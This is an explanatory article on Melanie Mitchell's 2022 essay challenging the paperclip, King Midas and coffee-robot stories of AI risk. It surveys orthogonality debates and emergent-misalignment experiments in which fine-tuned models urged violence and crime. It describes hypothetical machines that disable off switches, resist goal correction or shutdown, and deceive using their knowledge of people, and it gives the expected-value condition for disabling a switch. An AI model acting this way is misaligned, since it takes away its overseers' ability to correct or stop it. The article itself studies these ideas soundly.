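# Melanie Mitchell's 2022 essay on AI alignment and its challenge to the paperclip and King Midas stories

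## The essay and the thought experiments behind it

*What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* is an essay by the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, published in the online science magazine Quanta on 13 December 2022. It is about AI alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Many alignment researchers fear that a very capable machine with the wrong goal could destroy humanity, and they explain this fear with short thought experiments, the best known of which concerns a machine that makes paperclips. Mitchell objects that this fear assumes that people could combine intelligence with any goal, and that a machine could outdo humans at every mental task while lacking their common sense. She argues that psychology and neuroscience do not support this view of intelligence.

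Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico, and wrote the popular book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Her essay came out two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which she does not mention. She discusses large language models, the text-trained systems that include ChatGPT, only in passing, mainly for their "inability to distinguish truth from falsehood".

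### Paperclips, King Midas and the coffee

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He imagined one whose only goal was "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he suggests that well-meaning programmers could create such a machine by making a bad mistake in designing its goal system, and that it could then turn first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. The machine is a superintelligence, which the paper defines as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Mitchell took the story from Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which in her account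 brought the alignment view to prominence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, borrowed his story from Greek myth. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. His wish was granted literally, so his food and family turned to gold too, and in Russell's telling he died in misery and starvation. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell uses the story to complain that researchers in his field study how to achieve objectives but say little about how to choose them. He credits the underlying warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should first make certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". In a TED talk filmed in April 2017, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell called the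 mistake "the King Midas problem". He used it again in a 2021 podcast debate with Mitchell, where he compared Midas's wish to the objective of maximizing clicks on a web page, according to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council she sat.

Russell was telling his coffee story by January 2017, when he used it in slides for a Future of Life Institute conference to answer people who thought a machine would be safe as long as nobody gave it "human" goals like self-preservation. Suppose someone orders a robot to fetch the coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a capable enough robot that compares expected outcomes has a reason to disable its off switch. Fetching the coffee is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, while staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as a means.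 Russell credits the general observation to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

Russell's two stories illustrate different problems. Midas suffers because he states the wrong objective. In the coffee story, the request is harmless, but the machine still resists being stopped. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has both problems.

Of the three stories, only the paperclip one appears in Mitchell's essay. King Midas and the coffee robot are connected to the essay through Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which Mitchell cites in her closing paragraph. The book discusses the King Midas problem by name and, according to the LessWrong post *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, also contains the coffee robot. The definition of intelligence Mitchell disputes is Russell's as well, so if her objection holds, it also applies to those two stories.

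### The definitions she disputes

Mitchell observes that Bostrom never defined intelligence precisely, and she attributes to him and to most alignment researchers a definition that Russell later put into words. Roughly, an entity counts as intelligent if its actions are likely, judging by what it has perceived so far, to bring about its objectives. This is instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching objectives, whatever they are. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends, and follows it through the economists' theory of expected utility into AI, where researchers supply the objective "and the machine does the rest". Mitchell uses "general intelligence" more broadly, to mean the full range of human cognitive abilities, including social and ethical reasoning. Much of the disagreement comes from using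 "intelligence" in these two senses.

Mitchell then takes two theses from Bostrom. One is the orthogonality thesis, which she quotes as "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so you can't infer a position on one from a position on the other. Bostrom means that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". Russell gives an everyday example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*. Making a self-driving car a better driver, he says, will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

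According to Mitchell, the instrumental convergence thesis implies that an intelligent agent will act to "promote its own survival, self-improvement and acquisition of resources", as long as these make it more likely to reach its final goal. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) states more generally that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals", because those goals help each agent achieve its final goal. The coffee robot is a small example of instrumental convergence.

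The last ingredient is the arrival of superintelligence, which Mitchell defines using Bostrom's later description of an AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". She overstates his position when she writes that he assumed researchers would *soon* create one. Russell reproduces a passage from the 2014 book in which Bostrom says it is "no part of the argument" that we stand "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence". Bostrom's argument concerns what would follow if such a machine were created, and does not depend on when that happens.

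### The course of the essay

Mitchell opens by recalling that she learned to program on a Symbolics Lisp Machine, an old computer whose operating system had a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When she typed something that produced an error, she could type DWIM and the computer would try to work out what she had intended. It succeeded surprisingly often. She presents this as a small version of the alignment problem, since people give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions and want them to follow the intended meaning rather than the literal wording.

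Mitchell then gives two anecdotes that she finds amusing and alignment researchers see as a warning. In the first, a researcher grew suspicious of an image classifier that was doing too well, and found that it was sorting the pictures by how long each file took to open, because the different classes of image were stored in databases with slightly different access times. In the second, a programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into the furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backwards all the time. Neither system was a superintelligence, but each satisfied its objective as written, just as Midas's wish was granted as he stated it.

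Mitchell then turns to the two theses and the paperclip story. In her retelling, the machine uses its superhuman brilliance to gain power and takes all the world's resources to make paperclips, and humanity dies out. She grants that the reasoning is consistent if one believes that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, that people could "insert" any goal into a superintelligent agent, and that the agent would do anything to achieve it. Anyone who accepts these premises will reach Russell's conclusion in *If We Succeed* that catastrophe requires only "a highly competent machine combined with humans who have an imperfect ability" to state their preferences fully and correctly. The word "insert", which Mitchell puts in quotation marks, is also Russell's. In the same passage, he says that the dangerous objectives will be ones we have inserted ourselves, and that the argument doesn't require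 a conscious machine that invents its own.

Mitchell also describes the people who work on alignment. She reports that dozens of institutes have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem, while researchers who worry about present harms such as bias and job loss have little contact with those who worry about superintelligence. To many outsiders, she writes, alignment "looks something like a religion", with revered leaders, unquestioned doctrine and an all-powerful enemy. She borrows a joke from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who divides the alignment community into an Orthodox branch, worried almost entirely about AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them, and a Reform branch, which worries at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon. The comparison with religion describes how the community looks from outside and is not evidence for or against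 its beliefs. Aaronson's distinction matters more to her argument than the joke suggests, because the danger that worries the Reform branch can come from a user's bad goals, even if the machine has no alien goals of its own.

Mitchell then doubts that anyone knows how to teach a machine values. People are irrational and act against their own values, values change over a lifetime and between generations, and nobody has settled whose values the machine should learn. In her view, existing projects had done little to help machines reason about real situations. She is not reassured by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from behaviour instead of being given an objective. Her example is truthfulness, which we surely want in an AI assistant. But we may also want the assistant to temper it to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep a person safe.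 She argues that a machine must grasp humanlike concepts before it can learn such a value, and she calls this AI's most important open problem.

Mitchell then turns to what she calls a more fundamental problem. Most discussions of alignment picture a machine that surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks, yet lacks humanlike common sense, remains "oddly mechanical", and has no goals until people supply them. She argues that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility that intelligence could work this way. In her view, human intelligence is tied to our goals and values, our sense of self and our social surroundings, and the intuition that a pure intelligence could exist apart from them has led to many failed predictions in AI. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals as we do, through a social and cultural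 upbringing. She ends by calling for a broad scientific theory of intelligence, without which "we cannot even define the problem, much less find a solution".

### The argument in numbered form

Mitchell does not lay her reasoning out as a formal argument. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. The predicted catastrophe requires a machine that exceeds humans in all cognitive tasks, lacks humanlike common sense, and pursues whatever final goal people have inserted.
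2. In humans, intelligence is deeply connected with goals, values, a sense of self and a social and cultural setting, and no current science supports the possibility of separating it from them.
3. What holds for human intelligence in this respect probably holds for any general intelligence, machines included.
4. Therefore a generally intelligent machine would probably not have easily inserted goals, and would have to develop its goals through something like an upbringing.
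5. Machines cannot learn human values until they grasp humanlike concepts, and they do not yet grasp them.
6. Conclusion: until we have a scientific theory of what intelligence is and how separable it is from the rest of our lives, we can neither define the alignment problem properly nor solve it.

Mitchell doesn't state premise 3 explicitly in the essay. She writes "in humans, at least" in one sentence and is discussing a generally intelligent AI system two sentences later, so she needs something like premise 3 to get from humans to AI. Premise 2 also contains two claims of unequal strength. The first, that human intelligence is entangled with human values, is a finding if the research supports it. The second, that no science supports a separable intelligence, is a claim about a lack of evidence, which is weaker than evidence that such an intelligence cannot exist. Mitchell allows for this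 difference in step 4 by writing "much more likely".

### What she had argued before

Much of this dates from 2019, when Russell published an op-ed in The New York Times with a new example. In it, a superintelligent climate control system is given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and chooses to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell answered him in the same newspaper with *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. She wrote that such a machine would need the general wisdom and social skills in Bostrom's definition and the speed and programmability of a computer, yet still lack common sense. She called the result "strangely mechanical" and doubted that these traits could coexist.

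Part of her case there came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons carry out elaborate calculations, but we cannot load numbers into them to add up a grocery bill, and an intelligent program might likewise be unable to reach the arithmetic circuits it runs on. This argument applies only to direct access, since a program could still use a calculator, as a person can.

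The op-ed makes bolder claims than the later essay. In it, Mitchell put general AI "many decades, if not centuries" away, a forecast she did not repeat in 2022. She also wrote that "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper a machine's drive towards its objectives, because general intelligence could not exist without them. That amounts to a promise of safety, though she acknowledged that she could not prove the view of intelligence behind it. In 2022 she still held that a machine's goals would come from an upbringing, but she no longer said that they would be good, which a human upbringing does not guarantee either.

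Mitchell had made a scholarly version of the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The paper describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, and discusses both the paperclips and the climate machine under the fourth, the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. In that section she cites research on embodied cognition, the view that thought depends on the body, perception, action and emotion. The Quanta essay leaves this research out. She also quotes the orthogonality thesis as the claim that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", without Bostrom's qualifiers "more or less" and "in principle", which the 2022 essay includes. Without those qualifiers, a single impossible pairing of intelligence and goal would refute the thesis, whereas Bostrom's wording allows a few exceptions.

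The 2022 essay adds a discussion of alignment research itself, including the DWIM command, doubts about learning values from behaviour, and the example of truthfulness. Mitchell also draws a different conclusion from the lack of a theory of intelligence. In 2019 she argued that, without such a theory, talk of aligning a superintelligence belonged to science fiction and could not guide policy. In 2022 she treats alignment as a real problem and developing the theory as the first step in working on it.

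## Whether intelligence can be separated from goals

Mitchell wants a theory of intelligence because she doubts that a mind's intelligence can be separated from its goals and values. If she is right, the paperclip machine is badly conceived, since it combines a superhuman mind with a goal that no such mind would have. The evidence she relies on is in her 2021 paper, under the heading "Fallacy 4: Intelligence is all in the brain".

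### The evidence from human minds

The fallacy is to treat the mind as a computer that turns input from the senses into behaviour, with the body playing little part in the processing. Two early AI researchers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proposed that a system for manipulating symbols has everything that general intelligence requires. Mitchell thinks modern neural networks rest on a similar assumption. She compares them to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which takes in data without acting on the world through a body.

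Mitchell cites research on embodied cognition against the idea that intelligence can be separated from goals. Neuroscientists have found rich connections between the brain structures that control thinking and those that control the senses and movement. The neuroscientist Don Tucker wrote that "there are no brain parts for disembodied cognition". Psychologists and linguists argue that many abstract concepts, perhaps all, rest on internal models of the body, and they find traces of these models in everyday metaphors such as "grasping" an idea. Mitchell adds that emotions and the "irrational" biases of social life, often seen as obstacles to reason, are part of what makes intelligence possible. She concludes that human intelligence is a "strongly integrated system" of emotions, desires, selfhood, autonomy and common sense, and that it is "not at all clear that these attributes can be separated".

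The research supports claims about concepts better than claims about goals. If people understand abstract ideas through their bodies, that helps explain how they represent the world, but not what they must want. Mitchell's argument about goals depends mostly on the claim about emotions and biases, and she cites no studies for it. One critic of the 2021 paper found "embodied cognition" a slippery term. The critic pointed out that programs that learn by trial and error already perceive and act, and that even if human emotions depend on the body, it is a big leap to say that a machine without a body could not develop emotions.

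### From human minds to all minds

Even if Mitchell is right about people, the orthogonality thesis would survive, because it concerns what is possible in principle for any agent. To refute it, she would need a reason why no machine could combine great skill with a goal like making paperclips, and she cannot get that reason from studying human brains. All the minds that psychologists have examined came from evolution on one planet, and the human ones belong to a single social species. Bostrom used this point to argue that people care about loyalty, cheating and reputation because of how they evolved, and that an artificial mind need not care about them at all.

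But Mitchell's claim is about what is likely, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't address that. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI often confuse the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal with the claim that there is a substantial chance of its having a dangerous one. A still bolder claim is that intelligence and goals have almost no relation, so a friendly superintelligence would be a fluke. The post reports a small poll on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 respondents chose no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose the modest reading, so the wording may explain much of the result.

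The post also lists reasons to expect some relationship between intelligence and goals. Almost all developers want machines that are compatible with human life, and such machines may be no harder to build than others. Modelling social behaviour may also be impossible, or much harder, without some real sense of social responsibility. This second suggestion is close to Mitchell's view, and it would make paperclip maximizers rare but not impossible. Nobody has shown that it is true, but an argument about what is possible in principle gives no reason to think it false.

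### Müller and Cannon's two premises

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had already made a related objection more precise. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's survival to two premises:

1. It is realistic to expect superintelligent AI, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

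The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In one, a machine escapes human control because it has more of the general intelligence that humans have. In the other, the intelligence that can go with any goal is instrumental, since a search for effective means works equally well whatever the end. If the word has two meanings, the premises do not connect and the argument is invalid.

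They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, and even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A machine that outdoes us in virtually every domain should be able to question its goals too.

If the machine has instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that it would be dangerous. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, threatens nobody because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to think about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this should stop there. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that can work out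 that killing all humans would improve its chances, yet never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them that the machine could have the first thought but not the second.

They do not conclude that AI is safe. A highly capable instrumental system could still cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they accept that the damage might be catastrophic.

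### Why a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, answered Müller and Cannon within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely have a reason to change that goal.

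If someone asks a paperclip maximizer whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal, the machine needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Its current standard is the number of paperclips, so it estimates how many there will be if it keeps its goal and how many if it switches. It then picks the option with more paperclips, which is nearly always keeping its goal.

In Häggström's exception, the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer does the same calculation as before, but this time changing its goal leads to more paperclips, so it obeys.

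Häggström treats the Go player's missing thoughts in the same way. Müller and Cannon would expect a superintelligence to realise that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. But to an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the statement is false. The machine could consider it and reject it, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström therefore sees no need for two kinds of intelligence, since every mental ability he can think of would serve some goal.

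Häggström admits that this argument could be defeated by moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants. Moral truths might give the machine a standard other than paperclips, provided that they exist, that the machine can discover them, and that the discovery moves it to act. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but he concedes that his own reasoning has "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending. A machine that acted on moral truth might still replace humans if, for example, pleasure were the only good and other arrangements of matter could feel more of it.

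Häggström's reply works well against the idea that intelligence alone would make a machine give up a bad goal, but less well against Mitchell's doubt that a general intelligence would start out with a single fixed goal. People don't seem to have one, and Häggström partly concedes this when he wonders whether humans have final goals at all.

Mitchell's alternative, in which goals develop through a social and cultural upbringing, still allows equally intelligent minds with different upbringings to have different goals, which is much of what the orthogonality thesis asserts. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a discussion that one of the two philosophers started on the forum LessWrong, a commenter imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both grow more intelligent. Each might still prefer his own country, because the preference came from his history rather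 than from reasoning that more intelligence could correct.

### One word for two things

Mitchell and Russell debated this on a podcast in 2021. According to Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*, the motion called the pursuit of true AI "one of the great existential risks of our time". Russell argued for the motion and Mitchell argued against it. She said a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman.

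In *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint suggests that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligence". He thinks Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. Ordinary English allows both uses. We might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursues a short-sighted goal very efficiently, yet readily call a dog intelligent if it responds to its owner, though the dog does little to shape the future. Flint would have liked them to drop the word and debate whether machines with Russell's kind of intelligence, but without Mitchell's, could threaten our existence.

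That is a better question, because refusing to call a machine intelligent does not stop it. But Flint goes too far in saying that the two had no real disagreement about powerful machines. Mitchell also makes an empirical claim, that a machine could not become so broadly capable without acquiring common sense and humanlike values along the way. The debate Flint proposes would be about whether she is right, and changing the vocabulary would not settle it.

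### Goals that nobody inserted

Mitchell describes a superintelligence "waiting for goals to be inserted by humans" and doubts that anyone could insert them so easily. A commenter on the essay objected that many people who fear AI share her doubt and that it causes much of their fear, because nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into such a machine.

In this objection, the commenter distinguished two versions of the paperclip story. In Mitchell's version, people ask for paperclips and get far too many. The commenter granted that this is faithful to Bostrom's 2014 book. In the other version, developers train a machine to do something useful, but it happens to end up with a goal that they never chose and that is worth no more to us than paperclips. More careful instructions would help with the first version but not the second, because in the second the machine never adopted the instructions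 as its goal.

Mitchell's doubts about inserting goals therefore count against the story she tells, but they do not rule out the version in which the goal arises by accident. To rule that out, she needs her other claim, that a mind with emotions, a sense of self and common sense would not end up with such a goal. The critic who found embodiment slippery thought it plausible that AI systems would have all these traits, but replied that sociopaths have them too, and we would not want a sociopath with superhuman intelligence. The example counts against the idea that these traits guarantee good values, but it is weaker as a defence of the paperclip story, because sociopaths want recognisably human things (money, status, control over others).

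### Emergent misalignment

Since 2025, researchers have been able to study a mild form of the accidental version in language models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

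How often misaligned answers appear depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and was reasonably coherent, so gibberish did not inflate the figures. As a control, the researchers trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

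*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned. A model trained to give bad advice about cars, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a model no bad answers to copy and only rewarded it for being wrong. They suspected that this training drew on something the model already contained, because a reward is just a number that carries very little information.

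They found a candidate by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Several patterns had become stronger, and the most influential corresponded to what they called a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it improved misaligned models. Nadaf located a similar structure in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful training. Blocking that structure during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. However, blocking it also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it did not cleanly separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment.

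Later work shows that the effect is uneven. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a successful replication on GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed the effect consistently after training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers found that differences in response length explained most of the cure. The result of the security-course control also did not replicate in Nadaf's own tests, where models trained on the "educational" code gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for models trained on the insecure code.

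The broadest comparison gives more reason to think the effect is real. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. They also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

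These experiments support part of Mitchell's view because they show that a model's values, or at least the behaviour that expresses them, are linked. Developers who set out to change how a model writes code can also change its answers about violence, money and the future of humanity. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a goal is a separate component that people can install or replace without affecting the rest of the model.

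A model's values are only loosely tied to its abilities. The misaligned models in Nadaf's main experiment still averaged 85.9 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 96.3 when he prevented the misalignment. In one test by Wang and colleagues, training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely. If a small amount of training can push a capable model towards bad behaviour and back, its competence is not what makes it behave well. This counts against Mitchell's 2019 suggestion that general intelligence would bring restraining values with it, although she could reply that these models do not yet have general intelligence in her sense.

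In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the internal features linked to the bad behaviour to a million web documents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers derived from them did. Domingues and colleagues say researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. If the persona explanation is right, the models learned their bad character from human culture, which is roughly where Mitchell expects a machine's goals to come from. Their behaviour resembles human malice, and none of these experiments produced anything as alien as a desire for paperclips.

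## Whether a machine that understands us would do what we mean

The fine-tuned model that suggested robbing a bank at least understood the question. Mitchell's second objection, in her *Quanta Magazine* essay, is that the superintelligence in the alignment stories seems to lack even that much common sense. Although it is intelligent enough to outwit every government on Earth, it apparently doesn't realize that someone who asks for paperclips also wants to stay alive.

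The objection is older than her essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had imagined an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and later fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that this machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Loosemore (2014) developed this objection in detail in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*.

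### Loosemore's nanny

The nanny is a superintelligence whose goal is to maximize human happiness, so it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore imagines the programmers protesting that the machine's reasoning can go wrong, that a design error could make it act against their intentions, and that the drip looks like such an error. He says the story can continue only if the machine answers "I don't care."

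Loosemore thinks no intelligent machine could give that answer consistently. It would know that its abstract concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it cuts its searches short for lack of time. Yet it would act on its conclusion about the drip as if it could not be mistaken. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He predicts that a machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

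Loosemore also defends a safeguard much like the DWIM ("Do What I Mean") command that Mitchell remembers from her Lisp Machine. A separate piece of "checking code" would compare the machine's goals with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that a machine might rewire its programmers' brains until they approved. Loosemore objects that a machine that must ask before acting should have asked before it touched anyone's brain. That is a fair answer if the instruction is to ask first, but Yudkowsky's example was an instruction to maximize the programmers' satisfaction, which rewiring their brains would do.

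Loosemore blames the stories on the assumption that an AI reasons with explicit statements and stores its goal as one of them, so that a single bad statement ruins everything. He prefers systems in which many small elements settle on an answer together, each weakly influencing the others. He counted about seven billion humans as working examples of this design, and found no general intelligence of the other kind. Modern neural networks are closer to the design he favoured. But many people understand what others want and ignore it, so a machine with this design might do the same.

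### Knowing and caring

Alignment researchers usually answer that a superintelligence would understand its programmers, but that this would not change what it does. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong reply to Loosemore, applies this answer to the drip. The machine listens to the protests and recognises that its programmers now think its goal is a mistake. It doesn't need to believe it is infallible to carry on, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

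The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought a program could not subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell gave him the same answer, that the machine may well be aware of these problems, but they are "none of its concern" because people left them out of its objective.

The phrase "common sense" obscures this disagreement because it covers both knowledge of facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and a sense of what is acceptable, such as that you shouldn't murder a friend and take his things. An alignment researcher who drew this distinction in reply to Mitchell pointed out that a person can know the rule against murder without being motivated to follow it. A machine could likewise know very well what people find acceptable but use that knowledge only for planning, and it would need that knowledge to deceive us.

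This reply defeats Loosemore's argument if the machine's goal is something fixed and measurable, like the level of dopamine in people's brains. The protests then reveal no error, because the dopamine really is rising. The reply is weaker if the goal is human happiness as the machine understands it. A crowd begging to come off the drip is then good evidence that the machine has misjudged what happiness is, so its own goal gives it reason to change the plan. Much therefore depends on whether developers can tie a machine's goal to its understanding of a word rather than to a crude substitute.

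The traditional worry is that developers must give a machine a goal before it is clever enough to help them choose one. They can't ask a superintelligence what code to build it with. This worry was more persuasive when people expected to write the goal by hand. Developers now train a language model on an enormous amount of text before shaping it into an assistant, so the later training has a good deal of understanding to draw on. The later training may still fail to make the model act on that understanding.

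### The three stories with a machine that understands

A machine can fail its users in three ways. In a failure of specification, people state an objective that differs from what they want. In a failure of understanding, the machine misinterprets what they mean. In a failure of motivation, it knows what they mean but pursues something else. Mitchell treats the catastrophe stories largely as failures of understanding and compares them to science fiction about machines that "have misinterpreted human desires".

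If whoever grants King Midas's wish understands him and wants to help, he gets a heap of gold and keeps his family. But understanding him makes no difference if the granter must follow the wish literally. Similarly, the Roomba that drove backwards would have had the same reward even if it had understood what its owner wanted.

A coffee robot with perfect understanding knows that its owner would rather miss a coffee than lose the ability to switch the robot off, but it will leave the switch alone only if its objective gives weight to that preference. Similarly, the paperclip maximizer can know that nobody wants the Earth turned into paperclips, but this gives it no reason to stop because its final goal is to make paperclips.

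All three stories therefore remain possible with a machine that understands us perfectly, but only if its objective leaves out what we mean. Mitchell's objection does not refute them, but it makes them harder to defend, because anyone telling them has to explain how developers came to give a machine that understands what we mean an objective that ignores it.

### The coffee calculation

Russell states the coffee problem as a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the chances of what follows, and the rewards. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, failing to deliver it is worth 0, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Its two options have these expected values:

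- Go straight for the coffee: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- Disable the switch first: 1 × 1 = 1

The robot disables the switch. It gains only 0.01 by doing so, but it loses nothing.

Disabling the switch might also carry a penalty, perhaps for lost time or because the designers wrote one into the objective. With a penalty of 0.005, disabling the switch yields 0.995 and is still the better choice. With a penalty of 0.02, it yields 0.98, so the robot leaves the switch alone and goes straight for the coffee. The choice reverses at a penalty of 0.01. In general, if the chance of being switched off is *p*, success is worth *V* and the penalty is *c*, the robot will disable the switch whenever *c* is less than *p* × *V*.

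So the more there is to gain, the larger the deterrent has to be. If success is worth 1,000, a robot would accept any penalty below 10 to avoid the same 1% risk. A penalty that restrains a coffee robot would not stop a machine with trillions of paperclips at stake. The deterrent also has to be larger if the robot thinks people are more likely to switch it off. If it expects them to do so half the time, it would accept a penalty of almost 0.5 to secure a single coffee.

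### LeCun's answer and Russell's rejoinder

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Facebook, disagreed. In 2019 he shared an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell responded with a harsher coffee example, in which the robot has a button that switches off the human. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed.

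LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes. If a safeguard failed, he argued, people could add new terms to the objective, attack the machine physically or send a specialised machine to neutralise it. Zador added that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate. In the calculation, safeguards and retaliation both raise *c*.

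Russell replied that in the particular model he had described, switching off the human is the best action, even though nobody gave the robot a love of power. On the question of stupidity, LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said it stopped because the objective was wrong, and that a company full of clever people had put this objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun considered the episode unremarkable because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

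The Facebook case supports both LeCun and Russell. People do choose bad objectives, and they can correct them as long as the system cannot resist. But a robot whose only objective is coffee would resist a new one for the same reason that Häggström's paperclip maximizer keeps its goal. LeCun's remedy works on a machine that accepts corrections, and he and Russell disagree about whether a very capable machine would accept them.

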